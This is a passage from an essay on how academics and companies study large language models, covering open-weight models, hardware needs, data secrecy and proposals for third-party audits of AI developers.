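A keyword search of titles and abstracts will miss some relevant papers, so the true shares are probably higher. Even so, companies had nearly all the data on real use and published proportionally less about these subjects than academics, who had almost none. Companies may have studied the problems privately or preferred not to advertise them, but either way their data did not lead to much public knowledge. Strauss and colleagues also found that research on ethics and bias became almost entirely academic, so companies can't be relied on to replace outside researchers on every subject.

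### What downloadable models now allow

Academics no longer have to rely on models far smaller than the companies' own. The best models with downloadable weights are some months behind the frontier. Researchers can fine-tune them, look for the internal causes of a behavior, test whether someone could remove the safety training, and repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later. Almost none of this was possible with a GPT-3-scale model before May 2022.

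The largest of them still require a lot of hardware. The weights of Meta's Muse Spark Open, for example, take up about 1.6 TB at 16 bits each, which requires 21 of the 80 GB cards that many universities own. At 4 bits they would fit on six, with some loss of accuracy. Smaller models are good enough for many purposes and far more capable than GPT-3.

Two of the old problems remain. Most developers who publish weights keep the training text secret, so studies of memorization still depend on projects such as OLMo and Apertus. If a dangerous ability first appears in a company's best model, academics may not be able to examine it in a model of their own until the public has been using it for months. This delay matters more for hacking, where people can do harm quickly, than for a bias that will still be present a year later.

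### Auditing as a substitute

Besiroglu and colleagues expected academics to play a smaller part in testing large models. To compensate, they proposed that third-party auditors check developers' claims about safety, security, privacy and fairness. They wanted a task force to work out who would pay for the audits and how auditors would handle trade secrets.

An auditor could examine things that an academic with a downloaded model could not, including a company's newest system before its release, the filters around it, and the records of how people use it. Strauss and colleagues propose that approved academics get limited samples of usage data with privacy protections, that accredited auditors see more under confidentiality agreements, and that regulators be able to demand whatever they need. Companies that took part in good faith would have some protection from lawsuits, as banks do when they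 report suspicious transactions.

An auditor with black-box access, who can only send prompts and read answers, would have the same difficulties as GPT-3's early users. Ordinary tests of ChatGPT, for example, missed training text that it had memorized. An auditor with the weights from before fine-tuning could have looked for that text directly, and one with the training data could have checked for private information more thoroughly.

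An auditor with full access would not replace academic research. Auditors check what a client or regulator asks them to check, but nobody had commissioned the studies that found GPT-3's bias against Muslims or recovered people's contact details from GPT-2. An auditor chosen and paid by the developer also has a reason to soften criticism, and a confidentiality agreement may prevent others from repeating the work. Besiroglu and colleagues suggest that academics could take part in audits, which would let them study company models without joining the company. They would still need the right to publish their findings.
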